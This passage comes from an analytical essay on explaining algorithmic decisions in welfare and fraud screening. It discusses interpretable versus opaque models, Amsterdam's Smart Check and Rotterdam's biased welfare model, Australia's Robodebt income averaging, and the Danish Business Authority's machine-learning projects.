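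The paper's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

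That is a strong argument against buying a secret product, but weaker evidence about complex models. Experts designed COMPAS without using machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could probably interpret it if the company published it. Rudin also cites studies in which readable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods, and these are more relevant to the dispute.

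A short model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

Later research supports Rudin in part. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small. But gradient-boosted trees generally beat neural networks on such data, so a vendor who shows that a scorecard matches a neural network hasn't shown that it matches the best opaque alternative.

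Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared readable models on 216 real datasets. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas performed best at predicting quantities, such as an amount owed. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claim contains an error, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would be. An agency therefore has to try several readable models on its claims to find the best one. Billa and colleagues didn't test opaque models, so their own results can't show whether the trade-off exists. They do describe an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against it, though limited mainly to additive models.

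Rudin proposes two rules that would make organisations check whether a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one. The stricter rule would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. The milder rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. An agency can write the milder rule into a purchase contract without waiting for a law.

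It also has to decide how much accuracy would justify a more complicated model. Rudin expresses this as a quantity for the training algorithm to minimise:

share of cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

If size means the number of rules and λ is 0.01, each extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. For an agency with 10,000 claims, that means at least 100 fewer errors. The benefits agency would drop its interaction term under this test, because the term doesn't change which claims the agency checks.

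Readable models can be difficult to build. Someone who knows the field has to define useful features, the computation can be hard, and many organisations have no staff trained to build such models. Rudin replies that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. A vendor that charges for each prediction also has little reason to offer a model made of three rules that a customer could copy.

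### Images, text and minority groups

Rudin's argument depends on data with meaningful columns, which a scanned payslip lacks. The computer receives the scan as millions of pixels, and a weight for each pixel would explain nothing. Rudin accepts that neural networks are much more accurate on images than earlier methods, but maintains that designers can build some forms of interpretability into them without losing that accuracy.

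Text raises a similar difficulty, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. An agency can sometimes split the task between two models. For example, a neural network extracts the employer, date and amount from a payslip, and a scorecard uses them to calculate the score. Only the extraction is then opaque, and a caseworker can easily spot its mistakes by comparing those three facts with the payslip. This works less well for a claimant's letter explaining why she reported late, since much of what matters in it may not fit into any data field.

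Another objection is that a simple model can be almost as accurate as a complex one overall but much less accurate for a minority group. Suppose seasonal workers make 500 of the agency's 10,000 claims, and a mismatch means little in their case because their pay always fluctuates. If the simple model misjudges 100 more of their claims than the complex one would, accuracy falls by 20 percentage points for seasonal workers but by only one point overall, which many buyers would regard as a tie.

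A complex model won't necessarily do better, because it has only 500 such claims to learn from and may pick up chance patterns. With a readable model, a caseworker can see that a mismatch gets the same weight for everyone, and can ask for a pairwise term that combines a mismatch with seasonal work. The agency can add this term only if it knows which group to look for, so it should compare how candidate models perform on each large enough group as well as on average.

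### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried a readable model on real welfare applicants. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in June 2025. The main story appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city began designing the system, called Smart Check, in 2019. Until then, a caseworker reviewed each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it did investigate. Employees would still investigate and make the final decision.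 The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

Officials had reason to be careful because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to create risk profiles, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam chose an EBM because people could explain it. The model used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets, income, housing situation and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

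The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a model trained on such data will tend to score ordinary applicants too high. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively.

In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers had shown a different bias, wrongly suspecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

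The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled worthy of investigation, they gave more weight to those of Western applicants and less to those of non-Western applicants. Among the remaining cases, they did the opposite. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

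The live pilot took place in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city's bias analysis had not considered.

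These results are less certain than the first test's. The accounts conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, in which case the city had no direct comparison. The pilot was also small. If, for example, half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men, that would be 88 women and 72 men, a difference that chance could easily produce.

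Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed it, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Groot Wassink later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with such a bias. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they were biased too.

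### What the readable model secured

Because the model was an EBM, the city could record how much each feature added to an applicant's score. The journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model would assess them because the city had chosen to release several versions of the model, not because of the type of model it was.

Reading the model was not enough to find the bias, because nationality wasn't among the 15 features and so no graph showed its effect. The city had to look up applicants' nationality separately and compare the mistakes in each group, which it could also have done with a neural network.

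Being able to read the model was also not enough to explain what went wrong in the pilot. Lighthouse had the model and its documentation but still struggled to explain the drop in performance. It suspected that the threshold was too low, given that the training cases were so different from ordinary applicants, and thought the city could easily have raised it. It found the reversed bias harder to explain.

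It is also disputed whether the model gave applicants usable reasons. In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) accept that an EBM is easier to explain than Rotterdam's xgboost, but they call the EBM a partial black box because complex statistics determine each feature's score. They doubt that an applicant could challenge a selection on that basis, and note that the city never clearly explained why it hadn't considered simpler, rule-based methods.

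The criticism is partly too strong. An applicant who learns that her number of addresses added most to her score can check whether the number is right, even if she can't follow how the algorithm drew the curve. But she can't tell from the curve why having several addresses should make anyone suspicious. The city could answer only that past investigators had more often labelled similar applications as worth investigating, and those labels were the least reliable part of its data.

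The city didn't run an opaque model alongside Smart Check, so the case does not show that an opaque model would have done better. Some of the opposition had nothing to do with the type of model. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer features and to leave out age, but in March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate.

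## Tracing behaviour to the system's goals and training data

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check without analysing the model, because it argued that fraud was too rare to justify using one. Officials can also examine a system's goals and training data without analysing the model, by asking what its developers rewarded it for and which past cases it learned from.

### From policy aim to threshold

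Developers cannot train a model on a policy aim such as "fewer wrong payments". They first need a target variable, the recorded fact that the model will predict. They then choose a performance measure for comparing candidate models, and somebody sets the threshold.

Rotterdam's welfare model is a useful example because its builders wrote down their choices. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's internal report *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the city wanted to reduce wrongful payments, catch more fraud with the same staff and bother honest recipients less. The project team chose "unlawfulness" as the target, meaning that a person received more than they were entitled to. It did not use deliberate fraud as the target because the records could not always prove intent. A past case counted as unlawful if an investigation had led the city to reclaim money, or to adjust or end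 the benefit.

Under this definition, a recipient who forgot to report a new flatmate counted the same as one who hid a job. The rule as written didn't even exclude adjustments in the recipient's favour. City officials separate mistakes from abuse in individual cases, but the model's target did not reflect this distinction. In *Een pakkans van 100%* (2023), a letter to the council, Gemeente Rotterdam explained that officials consider whether the person knew or should have known about the mistake, and whether the city had informed her properly.

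The team preferred to measure performance by the hit rate, the share of people at the top of the ranked list whose benefit turned out to be unlawful. It chose this measure because investigators had little time, and accepted that the model would miss more unlawful benefits as a result. But the training procedure rewarded models for sorting the whole population correctly, including the thousands whom nobody would investigate. The team later recommended a measure that counted only hits at the top of the list.

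Rotterdam ranked about 30,000 recipients and typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 with the highest scores, with no fixed threshold, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues' account of a Lighthouse Reports investigation. A recipient's selection therefore depended on other people's scores and the number of investigators as well as her own file. She could move into the selected group even if nothing in her life had changed.

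The target also helps to explain an odd result from the 2017 pilot. Of the people with high scores, 8% had left welfare for a job or a course by the time the city drew up its list, compared with 3% of a randomly chosen group. The team suspected that frequent contact with the city predicted both finding work and losing a benefit for unlawfulness. If so, the city was about to investigate some of the jobseekers most likely to find work, because the model had been trained to predict only the loss of a benefit.

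### What the error rates show

Another fictional agency handles 10,000 claims, 200 of which contain an overpayment. Its model flags 500 claims, 100 of them correctly.

| | Overpaid | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,400 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 100 out of 500, or 20%. Recall, the share of overpayments that the model flags, is 100 out of 200, or 50%. Accuracy, the share of all claims that the model classifies correctly, is 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95%. A model that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 98%, because 9,800 of the claims have no overpayment.

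A vendor who advertises 95% accuracy is thus offering something less accurate than doing nothing. The model may still be worth having, because accuracy treats a missed overpayment and a needless check as equally bad, and the agency may not. If a missed overpayment is w times as bad as a needless check, the total harm is

needless checks + w × missed overpayments

The total is 400 + 100w with the model and 200w without it. These are equal when w is 4, so an agency that uses the model is in effect judging a missed overpayment to be at least four times as bad as a needless check. A manager can defend or reject that judgement without understanding how the model computes a score.

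The threshold involves the same judgement. The figures below show what might happen if the agency moved it.

| Claims flagged | Correct flags | Needless checks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70 | 180 | 28% | 35% |
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 20% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 140 | 860 | 14% | 70% |

The best setting depends partly on staffing. A data scientist at the Danish Business Authority told Asatiani and colleagues that developers there agree with caseworkers on which measure matters most in each project. If caseworkers have time to spare, it can make sense to catch more fraud even if it means more work.

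As with the seasonal workers, overall figures can hide differences between groups. Suppose this agency's claimants fall into two groups, each with overpayments in 2% of claims, and each group gets 200 of the 400 needless checks.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Overpaid | 160 | 40 |
| Paid correctly | 7,840 | 1,960 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Share of correctly paid claimants flagged | 2.6% | 10.2% |

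An innocent claimant in group B is about four times as likely to face a check as one in group A. If the model finds half the overpayments in each group, 80 of its 280 flags in group A are correct, but only 20 of its 220 flags in group B. A caseworker can therefore expect to find nothing wrong in ten out of eleven flagged files from group B. Overpayment rates are the same in both groups, so they don't explain the difference, and the agency should look at the model's features and training data.

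In practice, an agency can't fill in these tables from its normal work. It learns whether the 500 claims it checks were overpaid, but not the other 9,500, so it knows the precision but not the recall or accuracy. To estimate those, it has to check a random sample of the unflagged claims as well. The sample has to be large, because 500 unflagged claims would contain only about five overpayments.

### Whether priorities can replace a technical explanation

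Asatiani and colleagues quote 2020 guidance from the UK's Serious Fraud Office and its New Zealand counterpart on using AI against public-sector fraud. The guidance suggests that when a technical explanation isn't possible, practical or meaningful, explaining the priorities behind a decision "may suffice and may even be more meaningful", depending on the context.

The fictional agency could write: "We check 500 claims a year because overpayments grow until families can't repay them, and we accept four needless checks for each overpayment we find." A councillor or an auditor can challenge that reasoning, but would learn much less from a list of parameters.

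But the agency would have to send the same sentence to all 500 people. The sentence doesn't identify the facts that led to a claimant's selection, so she can't find out whether one of them is wrong. It would also fall short of the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Priorities can explain why a system exists and why it makes one kind of mistake more readily than another, but they can't explain an individual selection.

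Explaining a system's behaviour by its goals and training data requires a record of the choices its builders made. Rotterdam's audit office, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* that nobody could trace which ethical choices the builders of the city's welfare model had made. Recipients also could not see what part the algorithm played in their invitation to a re-examination. Rotterdam was therefore poorly placed to explain the model's behaviour by either its goals or its training data.

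### Past cases that somebody selected

An agency can label a past claim for training only if somebody checked it. These labels, which statisticians call selective, cause problems when the agency chose some people for checking differently from others.

Braun and colleagues give a hypothetical example, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose the agency overpays 10% of men and 10% of women. It checks 1,000 men at random and finds 100 overpayments. It also checks 1,000 women, all reported by neighbours, and finds 400. A model trained on these 2,000 cases will probably treat being a woman as a strong warning sign, although women and men are equally likely to be overpaid.

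Rotterdam's project team knew that its cases were unrepresentative. Nearly all past investigations had started with a signal such as a tip, and 50% to 60% of them had found something unlawful. Earlier random samples had put the share among all recipients at 10% to 25%. Amsterdam's Smart Check had a similar gap in its training data.

A model can make the problem worse by influencing which cases the agency checks next. In Rotterdam's pilot, everyone in the high-risk group already appeared in the city's fraud records, compared with 31% of the random group. Some were there only because somebody had once reported them. The team warned that the city might keep investigating the same people, who would struggle to clear themselves of suspicion, while others went unnoticed. It also asked whether people who had a lot of contact with the city broke the rules more often or merely got caught more often,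 a question nobody can answer using data from past investigations.

The features can also reveal the outcome of an investigation. An early version of Rotterdam's model learned that benefits were far more often unlawful if the recipient lived outside the city, for example in Breda or Suriname. The city would never have granted a benefit to someone it knew lived elsewhere, so investigators had almost certainly discovered the real address and then corrected the record. The team wrote a script that reconstructed each file as it was just before the investigation. Without such a step, a model can do very well in tests but fail on new cases, because their files don't yet contain the outcome.

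### Proxies

A proxy is a feature that is correlated with something the model doesn't receive directly. The benefits model with two features has no field for seasonal work, but if seasonal workers' pay often fails to match the payroll record, the mismatch feature will pick out many of them. Deleting a sensitive field therefore doesn't stop a model from treating a group differently.

Rotterdam's model had no field for ethnicity or place of birth, but about 20 of its variables concerned language. According to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. The city pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy, but a proxy can disadvantage most members of a group without matching the group perfectly. The city eventually agreed that the language variables were unacceptable.

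Once an agency has compared the groups, as Amsterdam did with nationality, it can test which features account for the difference between them. A feature that acts as a proxy for group membership can explain the difference even if nobody can follow how the model works.

### Data drift and retraining

Data drift is a change in the world that makes the training data a poor guide to new cases. The Danish Business Authority has found that sham companies change their methods of tax fraud over the years. Rotterdam's team expected both new kinds of fraud and changes in how city staff filled in records. In the benefits example, a law that gave claimants an extra month to report their income would make late reports rarer. Those that remained might be a stronger sign of trouble, or might come mostly from people in hospital. Either way, the old score of 15% would no longer mean much.

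Developers can respond by retraining the model periodically on batches of new cases, or by letting it learn continuously as cases arrive. Continuous learning adapts faster, but the same input can then produce different outputs on different days. Suppose a claimant whom the model flagged in March appeals in September. An agency that retrains once a year can run her file through the March version again and test what would have changed the result. An agency that uses continuous learning would need a copy of the model saved at the moment it scored her, and might still have to explain why an identical claim passed a week later. The Danish authority chose to retrain in batches to keep control.

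A fixed version goes out of date between retrainings, so somebody has to monitor its error rates. The agency also has to keep the old versions. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70% of the variables in the first version remained in the last. An explanation based on one year's model could therefore be wrong for someone the city selected in another year.

### What the agency must write down

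| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Definition of the target, and who chose it | Does "unlawful" include honest mistakes? |
| Performance measure, threshold and staff capacity | Why does the agency check 500 people and not 250? |
| How each training case came to be checked | Do the labels reflect conduct or past suspicion? |
| When the agency learned each fact | Did the result of the check get into the features? |
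| Meaning of every code and blank field | What does a zero mean? |
| Number of training cases in each group | Did the model have enough examples of young people? |
| Model version and training date | Which model scored this person? |

Rotterdam lacked several of these records. Its project team received 44 tables of data without a proper description. Nobody had documented how the city compiled its summary data on benefits and fraud, although managers relied on it for their own reports. The model also had a numerical code for each recipient's language, which was 0 for half the people in the training data. The city's director of income told reporters that the city didn't know what 0 meant.

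### How reporters opened the Rotterdam model

Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries for its investigation of welfare algorithms. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over the code. The city also supplied a list of variables and their importance, its own evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. The magazine WIRED published the results with Lighthouse in March 2023. According to the article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the city released the trained model only when it faced possible court action. The process took nearly two years.

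Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a file with charts of each variable. The reporters found the real records, without names or postcodes, in the file's source code. The city said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the data. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the reporters decided to keep it until publication. Much of what the public knows about the model comes from this accidental disclosure, which other investigators can't count on.

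The version they obtained, from 2020 and 2021, combined 500 decision trees and used 315 variables. Other accounts mention more than 60 features, perhaps because they describe another version or use a different way of counting. For example, the developers had split a recipient's district into nine yes-or-no variables, which could also be counted as one feature.

The variables included age, gender, the length of the person's last relationship and the number of emails she had sent to the city. Another 54 recorded caseworkers' subjective assessments. In one comment field, the system turned any text into a 1 and a blank into a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the algorithm used their notes.

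The training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken the rules. A representative set of that size would have contained about 880 people under 27, but this one had 52, so the city had very little evidence for the scores it gave its youngest recipients. Age was nevertheless the most important variable by far, and younger people scored higher.

### What the tests found

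The reporters ran two kinds of test. In both, they counted a person as flagged if her score was as high as the top 10% of scores in the training data. The first test, statistical parity, compares how often the model flags real groups:

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

This test can't separate the effect of gender from the effects of other differences between women and men. For the second test, controlled statistical parity, the reporters made two copies of the training data and set everyone to "man" in one and "woman" in the other. They scored both copies, so any difference in the scores had to come from the gender field.

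| Group | Real records compared | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| People who had not passed the Dutch requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Parents | Slightly more than twice as likely | 10.9% flagged with one child, against an expected 10% |
| Women | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher, and 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |

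Most of the gap between parents and other people came from characteristics that often go with having children, such as a past relationship, and little came from parenthood itself. For women, other characteristics partly hid the effect of gender. An official who looked only at the real records would have overestimated the effect of parenthood and underestimated the effect of gender.

Characteristics had larger effects in combination. When the reporters changed all the main language variables at once, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely as people with good Dutch to be flagged. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

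WIRED showed how this could affect one person. A typical 30-year-old man ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, where 30,000 was the highest risk and people from about 27,000 up were likely to be investigated. Changing his gender added 4,542 places, having two children added 2,134, the end of a long relationship 3,267 and money problems 1,959. The resulting single mother ranked at about 28,717. These positions are approximate because the city had supplied only the mean and spread of its scores, so the reporters had to simulate the rest of the list. Making the changes in a different order would also alter the size of each step, since the effect of each characteristic depends on the others.

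These tests show how the model responded to people's characteristics, but they can't show whether it flagged innocent women or migrants more often, which is what the 2.6% and 10.2% measure in the fictional example. For that, the reporters needed to know who had broken the rules, and the city refused to tell them. Even with that information, the results would have been hard to interpret, because past suspicion had shaped who got investigated. Some of the altered records also described unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results.

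They also questioned whether the model worked at all. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance graph for them, called it "essentially random guessing". That is probably too harsh, since the city's evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. In the 2017 pilot of an earlier version, investigators didn't know how the city had selected each person. They ended or reclaimed benefits in 40.4% of high-risk cases and 30.7% of random ones. Chance could explain that gap (p = 0.13), but the gap was wider for ended benefits alone, at 22.5% against 8.9%. Still, about six in ten people in the high-risk group were investigated without having their benefits ended or reclaimed.

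van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have found the biases before it used the model, by examining the categories in the data and their history in Dutch welfare policy. The language variables support them, since the audit office had identified low literacy as a possible proxy in 2021 without running the reporters' tests. Reading a list of variables would not have revealed the size of the gender effect, though, or that other characteristics partly concealed it.

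### What Rotterdam did next

The city stopped using the model in 2021, after its auditors had criticised it and the city had tested it for bias. The city told the reporters that it had changed the selection of variables four times but could never completely remove the bias. Late that year it began preparing a replacement at the council's request.

Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (January 2023) describes the city's plans for the new model. Developers would train it only on data about people whom the city had selected at random, so that it would not inherit the bias of earlier selection methods, and would use "glass box" techniques to make individual scores easier to explain. In the meantime, the city chose people for re-examination by random sample.

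The city paused development of the new model in June 2023 and never used it, and the Dutch privacy regulator asked for information about the old one. In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), the city told a councillor that a re-examination was a periodic talk with an income adviser, not a fraud investigation, and mostly uncovered mistakes. Braun and colleagues report that some people selected by the model only had to show documents, while others had investigators in their homes counting toothbrushes. A letter describing selection as a routine invitation would have been accurate for the first group but would have misled the second.

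By September 2024 the city planned to send recipients a plain-language flyer about re-examinations and to ask them afterwards how they had experienced the talk. In 2023, 89% of re-examinations found the benefit lawful, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel motie 'Check de gemeentelijke check'* (2024). The remaining 11% is about half the 21% that Braun and colleagues cite from an earlier random sample. The two figures may not be comparable, because the city may have changed how it selects people or what it counts as unlawful. If they are comparable, the old model's training data, in which half the cases were unlawful, would represent the city's recipients even less well now than in 2021.

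## Tracing behaviour to inputs, outputs and operating environment

Flawed training data can affect every case a model scores. Other faults arise later, when an agency puts unsuitable data into a correct calculation, sends out results without checking them, or uses a system in a setting its developers never planned for. Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, used no training data, and its arithmetic was simple enough to do on paper. Yet many people who received its debt notices couldn't work out where the figures came from, and the staff they rang often couldn't explain them.

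### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers' reports to the tax office often covered a whole year. In July 2016 the Department of Human Services launched an online system that compared people's benefit records with this tax data. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting ombudsman, describes how it worked. If the records didn't match, the system prompted the person to confirm or correct their income online. If they didn't answer, or left gaps, the system filled in the missing income with a fortnightly average from the tax data.

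Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year without saying when the job ended. The system spreads this over 26 fortnights:

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

She now appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she truthfully reported no earnings. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. A second woman earned the same A$26,000, but she earned it during her 13 fortnights on benefit and didn't report it.

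| | Income in each benefit fortnight | Correct benefit | Overpaid in 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman, real pay dates | A$0 | A$500 | A$0 |
| Second woman, real pay dates | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$6,500 |
| Either woman, averaged | A$1,000 | A$100 | A$5,200 |

Averaging produces a debt of A$5,200 for both women, although the first owes nothing and the second owes more than that. They get the same result because an annual total doesn't show when they earned the money. Glenn found that averaging overstated some people's debts and worked in other people's favour.

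The average is correct for someone who earns the same amount all year. It would also have been correct for the first woman if her employer had reported the dates of her job, because the system spread income only over the period of employment. A casual worker whose hours changed every week could get a wrong figure even if the employer reported the dates.

The false debt therefore came from the input data. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (July 2017) made the same point, that the information going into the calculation had changed but the calculation had not. Compliance officers had previously used legal powers to get pay records from employers. The department stopped asking employers and expected people to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held several years earlier.

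The tax data could be accurate and still cause this error. An annual total is enough to calculate a year's income tax, but a poor basis for a benefit that changes every fortnight. An investigator could equally trace the failure to the environment, because the department had moved the data from a setting where dates hardly mattered to one where they determined the result.

### Why people could not follow a simple sum

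Many people who complained to the ombudsman hadn't realised that the system would average their income if they didn't enter it fortnight by fortnight. The first letters didn't include the compliance team's phone number, so people rang general enquiry lines and waited a long time. Staff at service centres didn't always know how the system worked. The department could also add a 10% recovery fee, which the system applied automatically to people who never responded. For the first woman in the example, the fee would add A$520.

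A few sentences would have told her what to dispute:

> Your employer told the tax office that you earned A$26,000 in the year. We do not know when you earned it, so we have assumed you earned A$1,000 each fortnight. If you earned nothing while you were on benefit, this debt is wrong. Please send us a payslip or a letter showing when your job ended.

She needed to know that the department had guessed her income for each fortnight. Any technical analysis of the calculation would have helped her less. It would have correctly shown that her debt depended on her income, but she already knew that.

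The department also gave up most of its manual checks. Data matching had found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the roughly 20,000 with the highest risk. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 interventions, roughly 39 times the number staff had investigated each year. Asatiani and colleagues argue that removing human workers from debt collection let wrong claims reach citizens.

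That is correct but incomplete, because putting people back would not have been enough. In an interim phase from July 2015, staff manually processed 100,000 discrepancies using the same approach that the department was building into the system. An officer who divides an annual total by 26 makes the same mistake as a computer, and can catch it only by checking other evidence, such as a payslip.

### What the Royal Commission found

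Glenn reported in April 2017 that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made the decision. About 20% of cases ended without a debt after the person made contact, a similar share to the manual process, and Glenn objected to people calling this an error rate. But this kind of accuracy would not have helped the first woman, whose A$5,200 debt also follows correctly from the available information. The 20% also could not include people who never replied, whose debts were the most likely to be based on averages.

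The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, published its report on 7 July 2023. It found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and broken the income calculation rules in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Prime Minister Albanese quoted the report's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in his statement that day, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

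The government had already settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

The commission made 57 recommendations, including a body to monitor automated decisions in government, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A clear letter would have revealed the income averaging to every recipient, though the debts would still have been unlawful. Lawyers and journalists could then have seen much sooner that the department was guessing.

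### Eight projects at the Danish Business Authority

The Danish Business Authority, the main case behind the six-element framework, uses models that are far harder to understand than Robodebt's calculation. It has about 700 employees and runs the online register where companies are founded, file reports and close down. The register holds about 809,000 companies, which file some 292,000 annual reports a year. In 2017 the authority set up a Machine Learning Lab, partly because the number of documents was growing fast.

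The lab builds prototypes with caseworkers, and a steering committee decides which to use. Outside firms then put the chosen models into service and maintain them. Caseworkers remain responsible for judging whether a model still works and when it needs retraining.

Asatiani and colleagues interviewed people at the authority from August 2018 to October 2020 and studied eight projects. They spoke to everyone in the lab, two of the authority's own caseworkers and two outside caseworkers who help companies in distress. One of the researchers had worked there since September 2017, first as a consultant and then as a PhD student half-funded by the authority. This researcher was there about every other working day, kept a diary, and could check the code repository to see which model each project used.

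| Project | Task | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Check that a company's founding documents are signed | Neural network |
| Sector Code | Check the industry a company has given | Neural network |
| Company Registration | Look for signs of fraud in new companies | Gradient boosting |
| Bankruptcy | Predict which companies are heading for insolvency | Gradient boosting |
| Auditor's Statement | Look for violations in the valuation of assets | Random forest |
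| Land and Buildings | Look for breaches of accounting policy on property | Random forest |
| ID Verification | Read the machine-readable text on identity documents | Existing software library |
| Recommendation | Suggest content to users of the web portal | Not yet chosen |

A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, each trained on a slightly different part of the data.

### A fraud score and a missing signature

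The authority chose models according to how easily a caseworker could check the result. Its fraud model uses data from the business register, annual reports and VAT returns to estimate the probability that a new company will act fraudulently. A caseworker can't spot fraud at a glance from a registration form, so she needs some idea of what raised the score. The lab compared several models, and gradient boosting did best. It ruled out a deep neural network as too complex to explain.

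The signature detector is a neural network that nobody tries to explain. It takes a scanned document and returns three probabilities: that the document was signed by hand, that it was signed digitally, and that the signature is missing. The lab had about 6,000 labelled documents and set some aside for testing.

If a founder phones to ask why the authority rejected a document, the caseworker can answer that she has looked at it and it isn't signed. A data scientist told Asatiani and colleagues that this was why the lab could "get away with" a neural network. The caseworker's answer is also the legal reason for the rejection, because the law requires a signature. Here the explanation comes from the output data, which the caseworker has checked against the document.

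The arrangement is weaker at catching incomplete documents that the detector accepts. Caseworkers check documents that the detector classifies as incomplete or with low confidence, so one that it wrongly accepts with high confidence goes on to the next stage of processing. Asatiani and colleagues also write that a caseworker always verifies a customer-facing model's suggestions, but most of the checks they describe for this detector are on rejections.

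### The toy animal

The project's best-known error was a wrong acceptance. A tester at an outside firm gave the detector a picture of a wooden toy animal, and it classified the picture as a signed document.

The operating environment explains this behaviour well. The lab had trained the network only on documents, and none of its three outputs meant "this is not a document", so the network had to treat any picture as either signed or unsigned. The authority fixed the problem by adding a filter that checks whether an image shows a document before the detector receives it, without needing to find out which part of the toy looked like a signature.

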